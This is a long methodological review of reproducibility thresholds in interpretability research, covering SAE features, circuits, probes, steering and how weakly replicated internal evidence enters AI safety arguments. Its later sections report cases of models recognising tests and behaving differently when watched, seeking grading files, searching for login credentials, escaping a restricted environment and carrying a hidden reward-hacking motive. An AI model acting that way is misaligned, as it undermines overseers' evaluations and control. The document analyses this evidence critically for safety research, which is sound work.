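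*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) builds the noise into the attribution score, which measures how easily one could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. In the paper's illustration, removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. Someone who retrains once would prefer to remove the first, but someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model would prefer to remove the second.

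### Where the numbers come from

Some researchers ask for agreement between runs without setting a minimum. Barez and colleagues propose reporting the average agreement over all pairs of seeds. The *Case Study* on the website Mechanistic Validity grades SAE features in words, and rates their reliability across training runs as "weak".

For most of the numerical rules, published results show how hard they are to meet:

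| Rule | Pass mark | Best reported result | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues, whole circuits | Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples | 1.00 for a circuit of one connection (average 0.56) | Provisional |
| *CIRCUS*, connections | Present under all 25 combinations of settings | 2.5% of connections | Strictest possible choice |
| Anani and colleagues, components | Present in at least 95% of runs | Mean overlap of 0.97 between seeds | Convention, with a derived guarantee |
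| Mahale, statements | Most common statement in at least 80% of combinations | 73% | Convention |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, features | Cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of reruns | 81% of features | Convention (95%) and earlier measurements (0.7) |
| van der Ben and colleagues, label scores | Intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and twice the chance overlap | Correlation of 0.35 across random draws | Conventions from other fields |
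| Eftekharizadeh, explanations | Three conditions with the same seed | One model of four | Reasoned choice |
| Nguyen and colleagues, attribution | Standard deviation much smaller than the effect | Average p-value of 0.025 | No number given |

Few of the thresholds come with a derivation of what passing them guarantees. Among those that do, stability selection limits the number of false selections, a threshold of $\cos(\theta/2)$ rules out double matches, and the R-hat cut-offs for sampling chains correspond to a number of effective draws. Each derivation depends on assumptions and still leaves the analyst a choice. With stability selection, for example, the analyst has to decide how many false connections are acceptable in a circuit of 200, such as 1.5 or 6.

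## Whether a fixed threshold is the right standard

A threshold can be useful even if nobody can derive it. Speed limits are conventions too, and they work partly because everyone knows them in advance. The case for a fixed minimum level of agreement has four premises:

1. Results that change from run to run mislead the people who rely on them.
2. Adding a caveat doesn't solve this, because readers tend to ignore caveats.
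3. An analyst with many runs to choose from can report a favourable one.
4. A minimum announced in advance prevents this.

### Results that mislead

Song and colleagues make the fullest case for the first premise. If features change with every training run, researchers have to relabel them each time, and circuits built from those features are hard to check. Steering a model with a feature also assumes that the feature is well defined. Recurrence matters most when a company publishes an SAE's features but keeps the training data private, because outsiders can't compare the labels with that data. Song and colleagues accept a single run for exploration but want measured stability for claims about causes or safety.

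Instability misleads only if the claim depends on the part that changes, and a result with high agreement can also mislead. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared SAEs trained on nine copies of Pythia 70M that had different training seeds. About 98% of the features had a match in another copy's SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the mean best-match similarity was above 0.9. But when McCann applied one copy's SAE to another copy's activations, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. Rotating the activations before applying the SAE restored nearly all of the accuracy. The SAEs would have passed a minimum-cosine threshold even though they didn't work on the other model without that rotation.

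The high cosine of 0.9 is puzzling. If the activations of two copies differ by a random rotation, as McCann reports, their features should match only at about the chance level, roughly 0.2 at this width. The high value may be due to something the SAEs shared, such as their starting weights.

### Caveats and borderline scores

Méloux and colleagues propose requiring a caveat for any circuit with a mean Jaccard index below 0.8. A caveat offers little protection if readers ignore it, which is an argument for refusing to interpret such a circuit at all.

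But a verdict of "stable" leaves out even more than a caveat does. With 100 resamples, the mean index can have a standard error of 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.80, a circuit with a long-run mean of 0.78 would then pass about a quarter of the time, and one with a mean of 0.82 would fail about as often. Readers who saw only the verdicts would think the two circuits were very different. Every cut-off has this problem. Krippendorff's middle category, for tentative conclusions, replaces one abrupt change in verdict with two smaller ones. Printing the score and its interval next to the verdict is easy and removes most of the harm.

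### Choosing a favourable run

The third premise is well supported. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) studies ways of mapping between pairs of models and scores each map by a percentage called recovery. For a map built from only ten questions, the mean recovery ranged from 14% to 65% across five seeds. An analyst who tried all five and reported only the best would report a recovery more than four times that of the worst seed. Even an honest analyst could do this, because it is easy to find a reason why the bad runs went wrong. If a worthless result has a 10% chance of passing a test in one run, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent runs.

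Announcing a threshold in advance stops the analyst from moving it, but the analyst can still change other parts of the analysis. McCann set four thresholds before analysing a small network trained on sequences of brackets, and argues that this prevents an analyst from quietly weakening a claim that misses its threshold. One threshold required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of intervening on single components. The first prediction method gave correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five seeds, so McCann replaced it with another, which scored above 0.9995 every time.

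McCann acknowledges that this test could hardly fail, because the new prediction equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors. Of the four tests within a single network, three were bound to pass, and the fourth missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. The tests became informative when McCann compared networks from different seeds, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. The threshold showed that the first method was unreliable, but the later passes within one network provided almost no evidence.

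A result can pass a fixed threshold for the wrong reason. Mahale registered a prediction that statements derived from circuits would disagree more often than the circuits' right and wrong answers, by more than 10 percentage points. The gap was 33 points, so the prediction passed. Among circuits of the same size, however, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the answers disagreed more often than the statements. Mahale reports both results because the registered one alone would have misled readers.

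A minimum agreement score announced in advance works only if the analyst also fixes how to compute the score, and if a worthless result would score below the minimum. The analyst can check the second condition beforehand by running the test on random outputs.

### What a minimum encourages

Researchers who must meet a minimum will favour results that recur easily. In Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia 160M, matched features that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Deleting the 2,669 features active fewer than about 54 times per million tokens would raise the mean over all the features they list from 0.83 to 0.85, but it could also remove the features an auditor is looking for, since dangerous behaviour is usually rare. Song and colleagues call for better consistency among rare features that might be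 critical.

An analyst can also raise agreement by abstaining on borderline components, as Anani and colleagues do, so a standard that sets a minimum for agreement would need to limit abstentions too.

Less detailed outputs have a similar effect. If a statement has $k$ possible versions, two statements can disagree in at most about $1-1/k$ of pairs, which happens when all versions are equally common. Mahale's results can be compared with this limit:

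| Possible versions of the statement | Pairs that disagree | Limit | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 79% |
| 3 | 57% | 67% | 86% |
| 9 | 73% | 89% | 82% |
| 12 | 77% | 92% | 84% |

Runs disagree on the simplest statement about half as often as on the most detailed one, mainly because it leaves fewer ways to disagree. A vaguer claim is still legitimate if it is useful. For example, "The behaviour depends on attention heads in the second half of the model" might be enough to decide where to look next. But without a correction for chance, a minimum level of agreement would favour claims just for being vague.

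The last objection is the compute required, since training nine SAEs takes nine times as much as training one. Requiring ten runs would be trivial for a linear probe but prohibitive for many academic groups working with large dictionaries. These groups couldn't safely test a smaller dictionary instead, because wider dictionaries tend to share a smaller fraction of their features across runs.

Most other checks take much less compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that an analyst can resample stored activations without running the model again, and that several null tests need at most one pass through the model. Twenty random controls are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Researchers can also use one set of retrained SAEs to test thousands of claims, so the compute per claim is low if they publish the whole set.

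### Deriving a threshold from a claim

Instead of using one number everywhere, an analyst can work out how much agreement a particular claim needs. Suppose the claim is that the local learning coefficient changed between two checkpoints, or snapshots, of a model. The analyst runs $m$ chains on each checkpoint, and the chain estimates have the same standard deviation $s$ at both. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. At the 5% significance level, the observed difference must exceed

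$$t_{2m-2}\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

The multiplier $t_{2m-2}$ comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating $s$ from a few chains. With four chains per checkpoint it is 2.45, so the difference must exceed $2.45\times0.71\,s$, or about $1.7\,s$.

The requirement changes with the number of chains and the number of comparisons:

| Comparisons | Chains per checkpoint | Difference needed |
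|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.3 $s$ |
| 1 | 4 | 1.7 $s$ |
| 1 | 8 | 1.1 $s$ |
| 1 | 16 | 0.7 $s$ |
| 144 | 4 | 5.1 $s$ |
| 144 | 8 | 2.3 $s$ |

The bottom two rows are for an analyst who compares all 144 heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia 1B and reports any that changed. With a separate 5% test for each, about seven would seem to change by chance. Dividing the 5% by 144 keeps the chance of any false report below 5%, but triples the difference needed with four chains, to $5.1\,s$. If $s$ is the same for every component, the analyst can estimate it from all the chains together, which lowers the difference needed to about $2.5\,s$ without new runs.

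With four chains per checkpoint, the test would detect a true difference exactly at its threshold of $1.7\,s$ only about half the time. The true difference must be about $2.4\,s$ for an 80% chance of detection.

The same calculation gives a cut-off for R-hat. For a model with an LLC of 54, the draws within a chain have a variance of about 54 if the recorded losses contain no batch noise, so R-hat is approximately $\sqrt{1+s^2/54}$. With four chains per checkpoint, a claimed difference of 6 requires $s$ below 3.5, and therefore an R-hat below 1.11. A difference of 2 requires an R-hat below 1.01. For a difference of 20, an R-hat of 1.8 would be low enough, but chains that far apart have probably not settled, so the analyst would still need a separate convergence check. The calculation also leaves out errors that all the chains share.

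Claims of absence need a different test. Finding a difference smaller than $1.7\,s$ does not show that the LLC stayed the same, because very noisy chains would nearly always give that result. The analyst has to name the smallest change that would matter, $\Delta$, and show that the true change is smaller. For four chains per checkpoint, the standard equivalence test at the 5% level requires

$$|\text{observed difference}|+1.4\,s<\Delta$$

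Even if the two averages are identical, the analyst can use the chains to rule out only changes larger than $1.4\,s$. When $s$ is 3.4, that limit is 4.7, so the analyst couldn't claim that the LLC changed by less than 2.

When repeated runs all fail to find an SAE feature, the strength of the evidence that it doesn't exist depends on how likely each run was to find it. If each run has a 0.75 probability of finding a real feature, all three runs would miss it only 1.6% of the time. If the probability is 0.05, they would all miss it 86% of the time. The lack of a deception feature in three SAEs is therefore strong evidence that there isn't one in the first case, but almost no evidence in the second.

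The cost of a mistake matters too. Let $C$ be the cost of acting on a false claim and $M$ the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting has the lower expected cost if the probability that the claim is true exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+M}$$

If acting on a false claim does as much harm as failing to act on a true one, a probability above 50% is enough to act. If acting on a false claim does 19 times as much harm, the probability has to exceed 95%. A researcher choosing which feature to study next might lose an afternoon by being wrong, but a company that removes a safety monitor because a circuit seems harmless could lose far more.

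The share of settings that lead to a statement is not the probability that the statement is true. Mahale stresses that the settings form a designed grid, not a random sample, and all of them could be wrong. If the share were that probability, Mahale's tolerances of 95%, 90% and 80% would suit decisions in which accepting a false statement is 19, 9 and 4 times as bad, respectively, as rejecting a true one. That ratio determines how sure a decision-maker should be before accepting a statement, and agreement between settings is only part of the evidence needed to be that sure.

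Thresholds that depend on the claim also give analysts back some of the freedom that a fixed minimum removes. An analyst who finds a difference of $2\,s$ could decide afterwards that only one comparison was ever of interest. Analysts therefore have to record the claim, the number of comparisons and the smallest important difference before the runs begin. A regulator may still prefer a fixed number because it is easier to check than a separate argument for each claim.

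### Reporting several answers

If the runs give different answers, the analyst can publish all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report a confidence set, meaning every explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out, or a probability for each explanation. In the Bayesian version, the probability of an explanation $e$ given the data is

$$P(e\mid\text{data})\propto P(\text{data}\mid e)\,P(e)$$

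If two explanations predict the data equally well, the data don't change their relative probabilities, no matter how many runs the analyst adds. Forcing a choice between the two would hide the fact that the data favor neither.

Méloux and colleagues suggest treating the circuits from their bootstrap runs as a first approximation to such a distribution. Reporting only how often each connection appears can mislead. In the copying model in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for example, either component A or component B is enough on its own. If half of the runs find only A and the other half find only B, both have a frequency of 50%, just as they could if each had appeared at random. Readers need to know that A and B never appeared together, so the analyst should publish the circuits themselves or the main groups they fall into.

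A distribution is also useful when the average looks fine. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, a map built from 16 prompts had a mean recovery of 99% to 108%, depending on the seed, but 5% of its 500 runs fell below 89%, and the worst recovered only 44%. The map would easily meet a minimum of 80% for mean recovery, but someone who planned to build it only once would want to know that a run could fall to 44%. The spread also depends on what the analyst resamples. Resampling the models gave intervals two to three times as wide as the alternative did.

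Whoever approves or rejects a system still needs a threshold when the analyst publishes a distribution. Publishing the distribution lets that person choose the threshold, and they can usually judge the consequences of a mistake better than the analyst.

### Judging a tool by its results

Many researchers care more about whether a tool is useful than whether it finds the same parts each time. In Nanda and Clymer's *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says it is hopeless to look for a model's one true set of concepts with SAEs, but that a flawed tool can still be useful. He recommends choosing a real task, starting with the simplest possible method, and using a more complicated one only if it does better.

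Under this standard, the analyst would repeat the whole task with SAEs from several seeds. If every SAE helps an auditor find a model's hidden goal, it doesn't matter that the SAEs share only 40% of their features, but if only one in five helps, the seed matters, whatever the cosines are. The analyst also needs to compare the SAEs with simple methods. Nanda describes an exercise in which teams searched for a hidden goal that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had trained into a model. The teams with interpretability tools won, but he says researchers have since learned to get the same result without SAEs.

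*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that usefulness is the right aim but argues that a benchmark score needs error bars and a null test like any other result. Some important tasks also have no known answer to score against, which is a more serious limitation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from fully decomposing models and towards present-day safety work, which includes investigating why a model misbehaved in a real incident. A tool's success on test cases makes its explanation of a new incident more credible, but no score can show that the explanation is right. Investigators would therefore also need to know whether a second run of the tool gives the same cause.

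Variation between seeds can improve results. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines SAEs in two ways. *Naive bagging* trains several SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions, so that errors specific to one run partly cancel. *Boosting* trains them one after another, each on the part of the activations that the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. On three language models, the ensembles reconstructed activations better than a single larger SAE with the same total number of features and similar sparsity, and their features varied less between training runs. They also did better at detecting concepts and at removing misleading correlations from a classifier.

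Averaging the reconstructions is mathematically the same as stacking the dictionaries into one. Eight SAEs, each with 16,384 features and 64 active, become one with 131,072 features and up to 512 active. The combined SAE is fine for detection but worse for someone who wants a short, readable list of concepts, particularly since many of its features will be near-duplicates. The list would also be incomplete, because a ninth SAE would still add many new features.

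### Using the model's own neurons

Another way to avoid disagreement between dictionaries is to study the model's own neurons instead of training a dictionary. Each neuron in a feed-forward block computes one number and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the model's activations. Every analyst who studies neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is studying the same object. Researchers turned to SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, but work published in late 2026 challenges that reason.

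*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Alibaba's language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, although the non-activating passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out.

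*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons without further training or labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less accurately than trained classifiers.

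Analysing neurons instead of SAE features avoids the randomness of SAE training and the need to match features between runs. However, a neuron's direction is fixed by the model, so agreement about it between runs is not evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. Interpreting neurons also still involves chance and judgement, because analysts sample texts, AI agents write and test the descriptions, and a clustering method groups a neuron's activity into roles. Shone and Dunlap note earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same concern in reply to Goodfire. Descriptions of neurons, like the labels of SAE features, therefore need testing with new texts and a new run of the agent.

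Analyzing a model's neurons directly still requires thresholds. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations the analyst includes and what counts as one job. Two analysts could therefore agree on every neuron's direction and still report different percentages. A retrained copy of the model would also have different neurons, so a claim about a training procedure would still require matching neurons between models.

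## How weakly replicated results have been used in safety arguments

A safety argument combines evidence about a model to support a decision, such as releasing it. People *over-read* a result when they conclude more from it than the repeated evidence supports. To tell whether this has happened, a reader needs to know what the researchers measured, how many times they repeated the measurement, what caveats they gave, and who drew each conclusion. Relying on a single run isn't over-reading if the conclusion concerns only that run, or if a different method has confirmed the result.

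Some gaps exist however many runs there are. *Position* compares claims that interpretability papers often make with what their methods can support:

| Method | Common claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | The features are a unique set of concepts | The features reconstruct the activations sparsely |
| Automatic labels | The feature stands for the concept in its label | The label predicts when the feature is active in new text |
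| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts |

Over-reading can go in either direction and make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### One significant result in three runs

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on its own answers to maths problems and tested whether this made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. With ten test prompts, refusals seemed to fall by 10 percentage points, but a change on one prompt could produce that result. The apparent fall disappeared when they used 50 prompts.

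Three runs of the refusal test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the second was statistically significant. A team that had run the test once and got the second result could have reported, in good faith, that self-training makes models less safe. If the training has no effect and each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one of three runs will be significant 14% of the time.

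The two small changes also do not show that the training is harmless. Xu and colleagues report only that any change is smaller than about 11 points, and they warn readers not to treat this as evidence that self-training is safe without supervision. An interval based only on the spread of the three scores would be wider, from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 11.

Controls need repeating too. In the same study, the researchers counted a maths problem as newly solvable if the model had failed it 128 times before training and solved it at least once afterwards. When they compared the untrained model with itself, 7 of 25 problems met this definition. Requiring two correct answers would have excluded all seven, since each had exactly one, but over 110 such comparisons the stricter rule still had a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. Estimates of that rate from four evaluations of the untrained model ranged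 from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine evaluations to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the full estimate.

### Probes that recognise harmful requests

A result can recur in every run and still be overinterpreted if the experiment measures the wrong thing. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They tested four families of open models in five scenarios, with three seeds for most models. They compared the probes with safety judges, which are language models that grade a conversation.

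In the scenario that allowed a comparison on both tasks, the probes outperformed a pool of three judges at recognising harmful requests (AUC 0.98 against 0.90) but not at predicting whether the model's response would be unsafe (0.83 against 0.84).

A model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it, so detecting harmful requests is different from detecting unsafe responses. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B declined a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests scored this exchange 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses scored it 0.069. If a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, a perfect detector of harmful requests would flag all 1,000, which doesn't help find the 50 unsafe responses.

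The probes' advantage also depended on what they were compared with. They beat a simple search for refusal phrases by 0.385 on average. Compared with the best single judge for each target, they scored 0.018 higher on requests and 0.010 lower on responses. Li and colleagues describe the last two figures as exploratory because they chose both the probe and the judge after seeing the scores.

More seeds would not have exposed two flaws in the original data. Some prompts contained item numbers correlated with the right answer, and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. In a later study, the researchers fixed both flaws and trained new probes directly on whether the response was unsafe. The new probes reached an AUC of 0.983 on Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 on the other three models. On harmful requests alone, the Llama probe still reached 0.973.

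The activations therefore contain information about how the model will respond, and a probe trained to predict the response can find it. The original probes' ability to detect harmful requests isn't enough to support a claim about behaviour, even if their accuracy hardly varies between runs, as is common for probes. The original probes also weren't robust, since small deliberate changes to the activations reversed their rankings in all ten configurations tested.

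### Steering as evidence for a label

Researchers often check the label of an SAE feature by steering. *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) describes turning features of Claude 3 Sonnet up and down to verify the company's interpretations of them. Turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, made the model talk about the bridge.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a lot depends on steering, which is meant to be a safety tool and whose success is also supposed to confirm that features mean what their labels say. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's main claims with public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted features and achieved basic steering, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

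Ronge and colleagues conclude that current methods often lack the reliability that safety-critical uses require. They had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet and had to assume that different models have similar features, so their study doesn't show that the Golden Gate Bridge result was wrong. It does show why a few striking demonstrations are weak evidence for the method in general, since the person giving the demonstration can choose the feature, layer and strength that work best. Their sceptical conclusion calls for the same caution, because it comes from one fairly small model in what they call an initial stress test.

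### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could be dangerous in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to, but in more than 80 of them it mentioned that it might be in a test. For its *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, Anthropic used the model's activations to study whether recognising the tests caused the good behaviour. Anthropic had not included such methods in a system card before.

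The researchers trained one SAE on a middle layer and compared its features at two points in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On all four sets of misbehaviour scenarios, a feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content" was among the five whose activity had risen most. The top-ten lists also included features for word fragments and for colons in data files, so the researchers had to judge which features mattered. They checked that the SAE still reconstructed activations well at other snapshots, but they don't report training a second SAE from another seed.

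The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions. Ten came from SAE features and four from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "fictional scenario" and "real scenario". Steering away from any of them made the model mention testing less often. In some cases it also raised misbehaviour, to at most 8–9% of scenarios. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features from the same SAE, at the same strength as the ten chosen features. This reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misbehaviour.

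The random-feature control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. But with only ten random features, the p-value for a single chosen feature can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09. Comparing the two groups can give stronger evidence. If four of the ten chosen features raised misbehaviour and none of the random ones did, that split would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

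The model gave one response per scenario, always picking the most likely next token. Xu and colleagues found that an unchanged model with this setting still switched between right and wrong on 7.5% of 200 maths problems when they ran it twice. Such switching is unlikely to explain a misbehaviour rate of 8–9%, because none of the random features raised the rate above zero. However, an effect of 1% is one response, which could easily change in a second run.

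One of two conclusions Anthropic drew from this work is that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. A single direction that represents this recognition and affects behaviour is enough to support that conclusion, even if another SAE would lack the direction. The main uncertainty is what the directions mean. Anthropic acknowledges that they might mix recognition of tests with good behaviour itself. The features also predicted misbehaviour only weakly in 1,000 ordinary responses from an earlier snapshot.

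Anthropic's second conclusion is more reassuring. It treats the low rates of misbehaviour as a sign that the new model is "genuinely fairly aligned". Misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime, and in the main scenarios it never exceeded the 11% rate of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The inference is valid only if intervening on the 14 directions removed most of the model's recognition of tests. A single SAE misses some features, so part of that recognition may have remained.

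Results from an earlier snapshot make this a real possibility. In that snapshot, almost every direction reduced mentions of testing to zero, and misbehaviour rose more than in the later model, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic attributes the difference to later training, which it says had improved behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. But the recognition may also have been easier to remove from the earlier snapshot. If repeating the experiment with features from new SAEs produced a large rise in misbehaviour, that would show that the first set of features had left much of the recognition in place.

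### From active features to awareness

Anthropic used these methods more widely for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It trained one SAE on a snapshot of the model and used the SAE's features to search training transcripts for worrying behaviour. In one example, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model looked for files that showed how its work would be graded. In another, a feature for guilt was active when the model lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead.

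In steering tests, strongly amplifying a feature linked to a forbidden action often made the model stop or refuse. For instance, amplifying a feature for unsafe code suppressed the model's search for login credentials. Such a feature may therefore represent the danger of an action, and a reader who took its label as a sign of bad intent would get the direction of the effect wrong.

The researchers also found that vectors for positive emotions, such as calm, made destructive actions more likely. They tested a large panel of vectors and reported the groups with reliable effects, which favours results that arose by chance. Their 95% intervals cover variation between scenarios, but not the variation that would come from deriving the emotion vectors again from new stories. Two other parts of the study support the finding. The researchers compared steering in opposite directions, which cancels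 any effect that steering has regardless of direction. They also found the same pattern in transcripts without steering, where positive-emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions.

In its detailed analysis, Anthropic writes cautiously that features often active during forbidden actions indicated "some degree of awareness" that an action was unsafe or against the rules. In the case where the model searched for credentials, neither of the two main tools gave clear evidence that the model represented its actions as wrong.

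*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, cites the features for concealment and strategic manipulation in its argument about loss of control. It accurately reports which features were active, but active features are not proof of intent. The argument also rests on things the model did, such as escaping a restricted environment.

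Anthropic writes in the summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive", which is firmer than its wording for the earlier Mythos Preview. The evidence may be stronger, since it concerns a different model, but the summary does not state how often the finding held or what kind of awareness it involved.

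Neither the analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor the description of methods for Mythos Preview sets a minimum for agreement between retrained tools, so both are less strict than Mahale's proposed rule for regulatory filings. The closest thing to such a rule applies to a tool that describes activations in words. If its descriptions repeatedly mention a concept, especially at several positions in a text, Anthropic treats this as "solid evidence" that the activations represent the concept. These descriptions all come from one trained tool, so their agreement doesn't show whether a retrained tool would mention the same concept.

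The overall risk ratings in the later cards seem to depend on other evidence. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks remain low, given current safeguards and capabilities no greater than Mythos Preview's. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are evidence about behaviour.

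### Explanations in plain language

The tool that describes activations in words is part of a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the target model. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The researchers trained an NLA for each of three Claude models, and these NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

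NLA explanations often contain false details. For example, one may mention a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty. Claims are more often true when they are about general themes or recur at several positions. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, because they can't look up what a model "believes" to check claims about its reasoning.

For this reason, the researchers used other methods to check what the NLA suggested. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, NLA explanations mentioned the other language long before the model used it. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they found such examples in the training data. Finding them confirms the explanation far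 better than rerunning the NLA would have.

In another case, the model reported its own answer to a sum, 491, after a deliberately faulty tool had returned 492. The explanations mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, and didn't conclude that it had planned to deceive. A separate causal analysis using SAE features confirmed that the model had calculated 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool.

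The checks are less direct for the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so. The researchers read explanations at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model itself never mentioned testing.

Requiring only one of 50 explanations makes the measure very sensitive to errors. If a grader wrongly flagged just 1% of explanations, and its errors were independent, it would flag

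$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$$

of responses. The real error rate must be much lower, because only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. Still, 2 out of 50 is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation just above the 5% mark may therefore be no different from ordinary use.

The researchers also varied how much a conversation looked like a test, by rewriting prompts to be more realistic and by steering the model towards or away from recognising tests. Each time, the measure moved in the expected direction or stayed about the same. They conclude, fairly, that it can be used to compare sets of conversations but not to determine how strongly the model believes it is in a test. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, describes the same research under a heading that implies more, "Understanding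 what Claude thinks but doesn't say". Dubach (2026) accepts that the method works but criticises the announcement for leaving out structural problems.

A different choice of layer could have changed one of the main results. The researchers had an AI agent look for the hidden motive of a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in its reward system. Without the training data, the agent could find the motive using an NLA, but not reliably using an SAE. That NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. The output of NLAs trained two thirds of the way through mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them. The main NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is also at two thirds depth, so failing to find a motive with it would not show that none exists.

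### Several strands that share one tool

Developers can fairly answer much of the criticism by pointing out that internal evidence is only one part of a safety argument. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic based its judgement of the model's trustworthiness on all its alignment evidence, including many behavioural tests and work by outside groups. It used tests of the model's capabilities to decide what level of safeguards was required. Both decisions might have been the same without the SAE.

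Several strands are stronger than one only if they can fail separately. Let $q$ be the probability that a shared tool is flawed in a way that makes every strand support a claim, whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is false, all the strands will still support it with a probability of at least $q$. If it is true, they will all support it with a probability of at most 1. The combined strength of the evidence is therefore limited by

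$$\frac{P(\text{all support}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{all support}\mid\text{false})}\le\frac{1}{q}$$

If $q$ is 10%, the evidence can multiply the odds in favour of the claim by at most 10, however many strands there are. A claim that started at 50% probability can reach at most 91%.

Even a few lines of evidence can support a claim much less strongly if they share a tool. Suppose that a line of evidence from a sound tool supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and that each tool has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it support the claim whether or not it is true. If three lines from separate tools all support the claim, they multiply its odds by 25, which raises a probability of 50% to 96%. If the three share one tool, they multiply the odds by only 5.2, which raises the probability to 84%.

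The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests is a mixture of shared and separate strands:

| Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Features for fake content became more active during training | One SAE and its labels |
| Steering with ten SAE features changed behaviour | The same SAE and labels |
| Steering with four prompt pairs changed behaviour | The wording of the prompts |
| Exaggerating the differences from an earlier model increased mentions of testing | The outputs of the two models |

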